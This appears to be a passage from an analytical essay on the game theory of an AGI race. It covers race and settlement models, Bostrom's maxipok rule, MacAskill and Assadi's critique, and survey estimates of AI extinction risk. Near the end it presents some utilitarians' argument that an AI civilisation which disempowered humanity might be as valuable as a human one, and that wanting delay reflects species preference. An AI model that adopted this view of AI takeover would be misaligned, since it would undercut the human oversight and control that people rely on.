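Suppose one of the four teams in the earlier race takes full precautions while the other three remain at σ = 0.4. That team's chance of winning falls from 25% to under 4%, so its expected share falls from 0.10 to about 0.04. The race risk falls only from 60% to about 58%, because a careless team will almost certainly win instead.

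Cooperation between some of the teams can also leave them worse off. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since this reduces the number of competitors. If two of the four merge, and the new team is no more capable than the others, the race risk drops from 60% to 47%. Yet the merged team expects 0.18 of all resources, slightly less than the 0.20 that its two halves expected before. Each team that stayed out goes from 0.10 to 0.18. Everyone would like some other pair to merge. (A merger that also produced a more capable team would be more attractive.)

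Even if all four teams promise to be fully careful, each has a reason to cheat. A team that secretly reduces its safety to 0.7 raises its chance of winning from 25% to about 44% and its expected share from 0.25 to 0.31. The other three teams' expected shares drop to 0.19 each, and everybody faces a 13% risk of catastrophe. With two teams, the temptation is much weaker, because secretly cutting safety raises a team's expected share from 0.50 to at most about 0.505.

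A settlement that reliably divides the resources would remove this temptation, because it limits what a winner gains. The division doesn't have to be equal. If two teams with μ = 1.6 agree to give the loser a fixed share of at least a sixth of everything, both choose full precautions in their own interest. Among four teams, each loser needs about 21%, which is close to an equal split. Such an agreement must bind the winner after the race, when the winner may have enough power to ignore it.

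Whether one party's restraint does any good depends largely on how rivals react. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to slower, safer development if its rivals believe the commitment, because they should then slow down too. The Armstrong model gives the same result for two teams. If one team publicly commits to full precautions, the other's best response is to raise its own safety from 0.80 to about 0.92. The committed team's expected share then rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and the race risk falls from 20% to about 4%. If the rival doesn't notice or believe the commitment and stays at 0.80, the committed team's expected share falls to 0.38.

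Gan finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because the others slow down only partway. In an illustrative scenario, three developers take AI from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. These figures rest partly on assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and are not estimates of the real danger. In this scenario, if a linear valuer had a one-in-three chance of winning with or without the limit, the limit would raise its expected share from about 0.08 to 0.32.

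Gan also separates two causes of excessive speed: developers want the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the competition for the prize before the other cause closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated development. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% in a scenario with a lower starting risk of 25%. It is therefore a major cause, though its exact share depends on how one does the calculation. Gan argues that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow this race because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

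People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to supporters of racing and rejects it, arguing that they overestimate the benefits of racing and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares the race to a nuclear standoff instead, and argues that, under plausible assumptions, each side would prefer to hold back if the other did, but would build if the other built.

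The invented firms above are in this second situation. Building AGI alone is worth −5, so a firm that trusted its rival to stop would stop too, and assurance might be enough. This changes if a lone developer would be more careful. If its risk were only 20%, building alone would be worth 70, and it would have a strong reason to exploit a rival's pause. A linear valuer who gives a rival's win no value has the same reason, because if the other side stops, it can take its time, build AI safely and keep everything. Such parties need an enforceable agreement, since reassurance alone would not persuade them to stop.

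A higher risk of catastrophe may not make people more willing to cooperate. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it.

### When safer technology leads to more racing

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how rivals can cancel out progress in safety research by taking more risks. Such research may therefore fail to reduce the danger of a race that nobody can stop.

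In their model, two states compete to be first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by one level in each period. At any time it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes use a less powerful version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the competition and more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e below 1, so both states prefer losing to a disaster.

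In one example, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If using the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always use it. If the risk is above about 20%, they can both wait. If the second state then catches up before either fully masters the technology, both use the safer version. If researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, both states start using it immediately. Under the paper's other assumptions, this raises the overall chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

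A similar effect appears in the Armstrong model. Suppose a discovery gives every team an extra 0.2 of safety without slowing it down. In the four-team race, each would cut its own precautions by 0.2, leaving total safety at 0.4 and the race risk at 60%. If the discovery instead meant that precautions slowed teams half as much, total safety would double to 0.8. Safety research therefore has more effect in this model if it reduces the advantage a team gains by being careless.

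The concern is smaller when rivals are very hostile. Stafford and colleagues find that such states are already willing to use their most dangerous technology, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. In less hostile races, a small safety improvement could lead a state to use technology it would otherwise have avoided, so they advise researchers to consider delaying the release of partial safety advances.

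They also find that a state that is behind can be especially dangerous. If it minds losing enough and its existing technology has a fair chance of winning, it may gamble on that technology at once. If it catches up, it may become more cautious, because it can then achieve the same result more safely. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite when capabilities are public, because their leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. The results differ partly because the states in the later model can wait and learn, while the teams in the earlier one choose only once.

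Greater enmity never reduces the danger in either model. A guaranteed share for the loser would have much the same effect as lower enmity, since both make losing less bad. The guarantee would matter most to a capable state that is behind, which might otherwise see a reckless gamble as its only chance of getting anything.

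## Bostrom's maxipok rule applied to a settlement

Negotiating a settlement and developing AI carefully both take time, which could delay the use of cosmic resources by years while stars burn and their energy goes unused. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives such a delay would lose in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers had at least outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support roughly 10³⁸ simulated human lives a century, so each second of delay in colonising it would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if everyone were biological, with 10 billion people around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

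Bostrom argues that these numbers give a utilitarian reason to prioritise safety, although they seem to give an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years and policy can realistically delay colonisation only by years or decades, while an existential catastrophe would prevent it for good. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

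A simple calculation gives a figure of this size. If the future lasts T years and each year produces equal value, a delay of d years loses d/T of the total. An extra percentage point of existential risk loses 0.01 of the total in expectation, so the two losses are equal when d = 0.01T. If the future lasts a billion years, that is 10 million years.

Delay enters the settlement inequality in the same way:

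s(1 − x_S)(1 − d/T) > p(1 − x_R).

With even odds and a 20% race risk, the reservation share for a safe settlement was 40%. If the settlement takes ten years longer than the race and the future lasts a billion years, that share rises to 40.0000004%.

### When a delay is expensive

Waiting can itself be dangerous. Suppose that engineered pandemics and other threats carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year until advanced AI brings them under control. Ten more years of exposure would add about one percentage point to the settlement risk and raise the reservation share to 40.4%. That increase is about a million times larger than the increase from lost starlight, so the main concern with a slow settlement is what else could go wrong while the parties wait.

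Delay is also worse for people who discount future welfare. An impartial longtermist doesn't, but someone who discounted it by 1% a year would lose 9.5% of its value in a ten-year delay and would need a share of about 44%.

Bostrom discusses another exception, for people who think their obligations are mainly to those who already exist. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, and the loss of potential future people doesn't count. Existing people might still benefit from cosmic resources if technology extended their lives far enough. Bostrom thinks technological forecasts are too unreliable to justify putting the chance of this below about 1%. Someone with this view must balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before the technology arrives.

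If 1% of people now alive die each year, each year of delay is about as bad as one percentage point of existential risk. In the same race, a settlement that carried a 5% risk and took ten years longer would have to offer about 47% to a linear valuer concerned with the living, compared with 42% for an impartial longtermist. Concern for the living can therefore be a serious reason to race, unlike concern about wasted starlight.

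### Why avoiding catastrophe is not the same as maximising a share

*Astronomical Waste* ends its main argument with a maxim for utilitarians, "Minimize existential risk!" In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom put the idea more cautiously as maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He described it as at best a rule of thumb.

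Bostrom argued in 2003 that safety, which raises the chance of colonising the universe, takes priority over starting sooner, because any plausible change in the start date affects only a tiny fraction of the total value. But a settlement also changes who controls the resources, which can matter as much as a large change in risk. A party that gives up a likely victory for a 30% share may lose more than half of what it expected to control.

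If either side's victory would be OK, maxipok favours a settlement whenever x_S is lower than x_R. The party's chance of winning and its share make no difference. Two examples show how this can conflict with the linear rule.

In the first case, a leader has a 90% chance of winning a race that carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and its rival offers a perfectly safe settlement that gives the leader 30% of all future resources. Settling raises the probability of an OK outcome from 95% to 100%, so under maxipok the leader should accept. If the leader values resources linearly, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of all future resources and the settlement is worth 0.30, so it should race unless the risk of catastrophe is at least about 67%.

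In the second example, a weaker party has a 10% chance of winning a race that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It could instead settle for 40% of all resources, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the party values resources linearly, racing is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and settling is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so it should settle. Under maxipok it should race, because settling lowers the probability of an OK outcome from 90% to 80%.

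The conflict arises because a party's share can differ from its chance of winning. When s equals p, they cancel out of the linear inequality and leave x_S < x_R, which is the maxipok test. For two linear valuers who agree on the odds, the maxipok test also determines whether any deal is possible. Together they expect to control 1 − x_R of the resources if they race and 1 − x_S if they settle, so some division benefits both only if the settlement is safer.

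The leader in the first example therefore has a reason to reject this offer and ask for a better one. Its rival would gain from any safe share above 9.5%, and the leader needs at least 85.5%, which leaves 5% to bargain over. In the second example, the stronger rival expects 0.81 from racing and 0.48 from the settlement. It would offer the settlement only if it had some other motive or believed that racing carried at least a 47% chance of catastrophe.

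### How much a rival's victory is worth

Maxipok leads to the same choice as linear valuation for a person who doesn't mind which party controls the resources. Someone who cares about the impartial good might be indifferent in this way but need not be, because a longtermist can count everyone's welfare equally and still believe that one rival would use the galaxies to create flourishing lives and the other would waste them.

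Let v be the value of resources in a rival's hands relative to their value in one's own. (In the Armstrong model, v is one minus the enmity e.) Racing is then worth (1 − x_R)[p + (1 − p)v], and settling is worth (1 − x_S)[s + (1 − s)v]. The basic inequality sets v to 0, and the version of maxipok above in effect sets it to 1.

| Value of a rival's control (v) | Leader: race | Leader: settle | Weaker party: race | Weaker party: settle |
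|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The leader should accept 30% only if it considers its rival's use of resources at least 92% as good as its own, so even a fairly tolerant leader may have good reason to reject an offer that it should accept under maxipok. The weaker party should take the more dangerous settlement unless v is above about 0.70.

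### What counts as an OK outcome

An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, so a party that expects its rival to use nearly everything badly forever could reasonably count the rival's victory as one. If it also considers a partial share OK, its probability of an OK outcome is p(1 − x_R) in a race and 1 − x_S in a settlement. It should then settle in both examples, as the second row of this table shows.

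| What counts as OK | Leader: race | Leader: settle | Weaker party: race | Weaker party: settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side's victory, or a division | 95% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| One's own victory, or a division | 85.5% | 100% | 9% | 80% |
| Only one's own victory | 85.5% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

Maxipok's answer therefore depends on how much potential a party can lose before the loss counts as drastic. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post criticising the rule, sets the threshold at 10% of potential remaining. On this view, a permanent arrangement that left the world less than a tenth as good as it could otherwise have been would itself be an existential catastrophe.

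With a fixed line, a party cares only whether its share is above it. A guaranteed 10% is as good as a guaranteed 100%, so the party has no reason to risk the first for the second. Two rivals with this view, each of whom considers the other's victory a catastrophe, could agree on any safe division between 10–90 and 90–10, even if the race carried no risk of extinction. This version of maxipok therefore makes a party averse to gambling, which linear valuation does not, and more averse than the logarithmic utility in Drexler's argument does. His logarithmic valuer would give up a secure half for a 93% chance of seizing nine-tenths, whereas a party following this version of maxipok would refuse even a 99% chance.

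The same caution about losing can make a party accept very dangerous settlements. In a race with even odds of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe, the party has a 40% chance of an OK outcome. Under this version of maxipok, it should prefer any settlement that gives it enough for an OK outcome and has less than a 60% risk of catastrophe. A linear valuer offered half of everything would refuse if the settlement's risk exceeded 20%.

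Below the threshold for an OK outcome, maxipok favors gambling. A party guaranteed a 9% share should prefer a 1% chance of total victory, because it considers 9% no better than extinction. If eleven rivals who place no value on one another's shares divided everything equally, each would get about 9.1% and consider the agreement a catastrophe. Nine such rivals would get about 11.1% each and consider the result OK. A party that values shares linearly has no reason to treat these two agreements so differently.

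Someone who uses maxipok in negotiations should say which outcomes are OK before applying it, and should be suspicious if the rule's recommendation depends on whether a share is just above or below the threshold for an OK outcome.

### MacAskill and Assadi's objection

The forum post summarises *Beyond Existential Risk*, in which William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, writing for Forethought, argue against treating existential risk as the only priority. They quote Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. They call this condition Dichotomy and define it more precisely as the claim that the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or very high value, and that no available action can produce much in between.

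If that condition fails, lowering existential risk can make the future worse in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make all future civilisation 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control and reducing diversity. Maxipok would favour this government even though it lowers the future's expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, where 1 is the value of survival without the 5% loss and 0 is the value of extinction.

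They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Compared with a baseline b, an action x changes the total by

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. The world government gains 0.01 in existential impact and loses 0.05 in trajectory impact.

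The same formula explains the two settlement examples if racing is the baseline. The leader gains 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 from greater safety but loses 0.60 because its expected share falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The weaker party loses only 0.01 from greater danger, because it had little chance of benefiting from survival. It gains 0.24 from its larger share. A linear valuer adds the two terms, while under maxipok only the sign of P_x − P_b matters.

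### Does every good future become a near-best one?

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. If this were true, a rival's victory would be nearly as good as one's own. That would put v close to 1, and maxipok would usually be right. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid the arguments that could change his mind.

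They also consider whether wealth could produce convergence without such a moral discovery. Because personal consumption has diminishing returns, a very rich person with even a weak wish to do good might eventually spend most of their money on it. But some people may want ever more resources for themselves, as collectors want stamps, or may spend the surplus on building more and more temples to their god. Such people could value additional resources as linearly as any longtermist while producing little that the longtermist values.

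Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a low ceiling, so most surviving civilisations come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to approach, but high enough that the present world is still far below it. They also doubt that badness has a similar limit. If it doesn't, futures could range from slightly to astronomically bad, so there would still be more than two kinds of outcome.

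A third possibility is that the best use of resources produces vastly more value than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this. In one survey they cite, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests less extreme differences. If the best uses are that much better, a party intent on those uses should set v close to 0, as the basic inequality does.

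### What a divided future changes

MacAskill and Assadi argue that even then, different groups could divide the universe. If only one group used its resources in the best way, the future could have anywhere from almost none to all of its possible value, depending on how much that group controlled.

A settlement is a deliberate way to create a future of intermediate value. If two linear valuers place no value on each other's victories, a race for total control gives each of them either everything or nothing, so Dichotomy holds. Dichotomy fails once an enforceable division is available, because each side can then have 30%, 50% or any other fraction. The option to settle therefore undermines the assumption that would justify using existential risk alone to decide whether to settle.

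The commenter who proposed the 10% line accepts a version of this. They think most permanent departures from the best futures would leave the world below the line, but concede that a 50–50 split between a civilisation that uses its resources well and one that doesn't would be an exception.

Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that division could support Dichotomy if there were enough groups. Good and bad uses of resources would average out, so most surviving futures would have similar total value, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of using its resources well. If one group controls everything, the future has either the maximum value or none. With two equal groups, there is a 49% chance of no value, a 42% chance of half the maximum and a 9% chance of the maximum. With a thousand equal groups, the future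 will almost certainly have between 25% and 35% of the maximum value.

The average is 30% in every case, so a linear valuer doesn't benefit from the greater certainty. It would still gain as much as before from raising that average or getting a larger share for groups that use resources well. The commenter argues that such an average would be hard to shift. That may be true of a universe divided among thousands of groups, but a settlement between two rivals can change each side's share by tens of percentage points.

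MacAskill and Assadi also answer the worry that nothing short of a catastrophe has lasting effects. They think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack because they are so far apart, and that AGI could enforce laws or constitutions indefinitely. The first division of cosmic resources might then be permanent, which would make it more important to get the division right and make a bad bargain much harder to undo.

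### Maxipok as something rivals can agree on

Some replies to *Against Maxipok* defend maxipok on practical grounds. One argues that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. It also objects that MacAskill and Assadi refute a stronger principle than Bostrom's and don't show that their alternatives would work better in practice.

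Another reply is that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but find it much harder to agree on anything that would lock in particular values. This is an advantage in bargaining, because rivals who each regard the other's victory as OK need to agree only that a settlement is safer than a race. Linear valuers must also agree on how to divide the future, which brings back the disputes about who is likely to win. An agreement to slow AI development avoids some of these disputes because it need not divide the future.

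But rivals also have to know which course is safer. A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, objects that people don't know how to reduce existential risk, or even whether slowing AI development would be better than pressing on. Since maxipok depends only on whether x_S is below x_R, a small error in either estimate can reverse the choice when the two are close. The linear rule is more stable if the share on offer is far from the party's chance of winning. For example, the leader offered a 30% share would race whether the race risk was 5% or 50%.

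### The argument for pursuing utopia

Some utilitarians take the opposite position to maxipok. They argue that people should worry less about the probability of doom and more about the probability of utopia, meaning a future that uses nearly all its resources in the way that produces the most welfare.

Risk-neutral longtermists think the best futures could be far better than merely good ones. By the estimates in Bostrom's 2003 paper, a star could support 10 billion biological humans or the computing power for about 10²⁵ simulated minds. If each simulated life is as good as a biological one, the second use is worth 10¹⁵ times as much. A utilitarian who accepted this comparison would consider a universe with 10 billion happy people around every star hardly better than extinction, though it would seem wonderful to almost anyone.

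Let p now be the probability that utilitarians, or an AI that shares their aims, control the future if no catastrophe occurs. The expected value of the future is p(1 − x_R). Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01(1 − x_R), while lowering x_R by one point adds 0.01p. The first is more valuable by a factor of

(1 − x_R)/p.

With p = 0.05 and x_R = 0.2, the future is worth 0.04. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.008, which is 16 times the 0.0005 gained by lowering the risk by one point. If p were 0.5, raising it would add only 1.6 times as much as lowering the risk, and a party almost certain to win would gain more by lowering the risk.

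MacAskill reaches a related conclusion in essays on improving the future beyond mere survival. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he uses an illustrative existential risk of 20% and suggests that a future without catastrophe would achieve 10% or less of its possible value. At 20% and 10%, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Eliminating existential risk would raise it to 0.10, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 0.80. The second gain is 36 times the first (0.72 compared with 0.02). MacAskill says that this part of his argument requires only that existential risk be below 90%, though it weakens as the risk rises.

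These ratios measure the size of the gains but not the difficulty of achieving them. If raising p by one point took 20 times as much work as lowering x_R by one point, working on risk would be the better choice even at 16 to 1. The argument also requires great confidence in one theory of value. A universe in which all matter had been turned into simulated brains would horrify many people, and a utilitarian with some doubt about the theory has a reason to give weight to their judgement.

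### Why this would mean defecting against everyone else

In a race for total control, one faction can raise its chance of winning only by lowering someone else's. Critics therefore describe pursuing one's own utopia as defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The defecting faction relies on everyone else to prevent extinction while it tries to take control of the future from them.

Under the linear rule, a faction with a 5% chance of winning would gain by raising its chance to 6% even if doing so increased the race risk from 20% to 33%. Everyone else's combined expected share would fall from 76% to about 63%.

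If others reason the same way, the gains disappear. Suppose 20 factions each start with a 5% chance of winning. Each can try to gain one percentage point, but the attempt adds half a point to the race risk. A faction that does this alone raises its expected share from 4% to about 4.8%. If all 20 do it, their efforts cancel out, the race risk rises from 20% to 30%, and each faction's expected share falls to 3.5%.

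Defenders of the argument accept that compromise can be justified, but say that a party should decide how much to cooperate based on what best serves its own values. A settlement may serve those values very well. The faction above should accept any safe share over 4%, and a safe 10% would be worth as much to it as raising its chance of winning from 5% to 12.5%. Even a 20% chance of controlling half the universe would be worth twice as much as a 5% chance of controlling all of it.

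Utilitarians would give up especially little in a compromise if most other factions had modest wants. A few planets, or even a few galaxies, might satisfy people who care mainly about the welfare of those alive today, and utilitarians could have most of the rest. But a powerful rival could demand more than it needs to satisfy its wants. If it controls half the military strength or computing power, it may demand half the universe, even if it has little use for it.

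## How likely a catastrophe is and how much value it destroys

To apply the inequality, a linear valuer needs to know how likely a catastrophe is if the parties race and how likely it is if they settle. Surveys usually ask instead for the overall chance that AI causes a catastrophe. They also tend to treat human extinction and permanent disempowerment as a single outcome, without asking what AI systems would do with the resources they took.

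### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known figures come from a survey series that began in 2016. The latest, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, wrote to 19,874 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023, and about 10% replied. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

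The answers behind these averages varied widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the quartiles of the 2024 answers were 1%, 10% and 25%, and some researchers answered 100%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The exact wording of the question seems to matter less. AI Impacts gives different researchers different versions, one of which asks only about the next hundred years, but its *FAQ* reports that all three had a median answer of 5% or 10% in 2023. Who answers may matter more, because AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places it recruits from.

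The answers are also nearly two years old. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how researchers who once expected the worst dangers in perhaps a decade now expect them within a few years, though many of their premises remain contested. Nobody has asked the 2024 respondents whether they have also changed their minds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the 2023 question to 241 models, but models learn from human writing, so their answers can't replace asking the respondents again, and their agreement with human experts is weak evidence that the experts are right.

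People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In a February 2026 survey, 59 of them gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They may know more about the risk, but people also choose this work because they are worried.

Some individual researchers give higher estimates. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody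 knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the survey's because they leave out disempowerment without extinction, and two of the three cover only the next ten years.

Nordic experts are just as divided. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts from the region about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Some thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and others said too little is known to give a figure.

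Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to such predictions in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Her objection is a good reason not to treat a survey median as a measurement of the risk. But a party offered a settlement still has to accept or refuse it, and refusing because the risk is unknown means acting as if the risk were low.

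### How much of the risk comes from racing

None of these questions asks how much safer the world would be if rivals settled. Someone who answers 10% is averaging over futures with a race and futures without one. If r is the probability they give to a race, their overall estimate is

r·x_R + (1 − r)·x_S.

The same survey answer can imply different bargaining ranges. Suppose a respondent puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks a race is 80% likely. If they believe a settlement would be completely safe, their race risk must be 12.5%, and two rivals who shared these beliefs would have 12.5% of all resources to bargain over. If they think a settlement would carry a 5% risk, their race risk is 11.25% and the bargaining range is about 6.6%. If they think a settlement would be just as dangerous as a race, both risks are 10% and the rivals have nothing to bargain over.

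Overall estimates also include futures in which nobody builds very powerful AI. One commenter on Hanania's article makes this point, and another adds that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance that anyone builds AI capable of causing one at 50%, the implied risk if someone does build it is 20%. A party deciding whether to race for cosmic resources should use the 20% figure, because it can't win those resources without such AI.

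Researchers don't agree on whether slowing AI development would help. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Their answers presumably reflect hopes for medicine and growth as well as fear of catastrophe, but they don't suggest a consensus that speed is the main danger.

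In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is also a reason to fear a race.

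However, the 10% and 2% estimates are not the risks of a race and a settlement, because they apply to different levels of AI capability. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, whereas in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. A settlement that shared out the galaxies would still have to produce the second kind of AI, with more care. The panel's catastrophe also differs from an existential one, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and AI could permanently disempower people without killing them. An earlier forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked experts and superforecasters about extinction. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% put the chance that AI causes it by 2100 between less than one in a million and 37%.

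Two other surveys attach conditions to their questions. In an MIT AI Risk Initiative study described in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if the world doesn't adopt more safeguards. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is far short of existential. Before a Harvard event, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment if development continues "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that these people had chosen to attend, so we can't attribute the gap between their answers and the researchers' to the word "unimpeded" alone.

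A worked scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) again starts from the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% risk of irreversibly losing control of AI at full speed. In one alternative, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path up to a year late. The risk falls to 8% if safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet its limits on monthly danger and delay.

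Gan's model also shows why a delay alone may not help much. Each advance to a stronger system carries some risk, and so does each month of running existing systems. Slowing down leaves the first risk unchanged and adds to the second. The fall to 8% therefore depends on what the developer learns during the delay, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

A settlement could also be quite dangerous even if everyone kept to it. The AI Futures Project suggests capping existential risk at 1% a month for each company. A single developer that stayed at that limit for 30 months, the longest development period in Gan's scenario, would run a total risk of about 26%.

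### What share these estimates would justify

The table uses the three quartiles from the 2024 survey and Irving's 50% as the race risk. For each, it gives the reservation share for a completely safe settlement and for one that halves the risk. These are estimates of overall risk, so the true risk from a race is probably somewhat higher.

| Race risk | Settlement risk | Reservation share, p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
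|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 29.7% | 49.5% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 29.8% | 49.7% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 27.0% | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 28.4% | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 25.7% | 42.9% | 68.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |

At the survey's median risk estimate of 10%, a party with an even chance of winning should give up at most 5 percentage points of the resources for complete safety, and less than 3 points if the settlement only halves the risk. With margins this small, a slight disagreement about the odds could prevent a deal. If each side thought it had a 53% chance of winning, the two would together demand 95.4% of all resources for a completely safe settlement, but 100.4%, more than there is to divide, for one that halved the risk.

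A leader with an 80% chance of winning would accept an equal split in only one row of the table, where the race risk is 50% and the settlement removes all of it. Such a leader would also accept an equal split in Gan's scenario, where the race risk is 75% and the settlement risk is 8%. There, the leader should accept any share above about 22%, and a party with even odds of winning should accept any share above about 14%.

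The danger of a catastrophe may therefore give linear valuers a strong or a weak reason to settle, depending on which risk estimate they believe. A quarter of the surveyed researchers put the risk so low that a settlement could give the parties at most one percentage point of all resources to bargain over. If the estimates near the top of the range are right, even a strong leader in the race should make large concessions.

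### If AI systems build something of value

In the basic inequality, every existential catastrophe has a value of zero. That is reasonable if an asteroid or a pandemic kills everyone and nothing replaces them. But AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity might settle other galaxies and build their own civilisation. Some utilitarians argue that people who count all welfare impartially can't dismiss that civilisation just because its members aren't human.

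Some utilitarians compare an AI takeover to the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to the next. In both cases everyone alive loses everything, but intelligent life continues. On this view, the usual longtermist argument for delaying AI relies on an unstated preference for the human species. These utilitarians object that people who call for delay rarely give evidence that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. They don't claim to have shown that it would be as good, though some of them find that plausible.

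Let a be the value of an AI-run future, on the scale where controlling everything oneself is worth 1. Racing is now worth p(1 − x_R) + a·x_R, so the reservation share for a safe settlement is

p − x_R(p − a).

With a 20% race risk, this gives the following shares.

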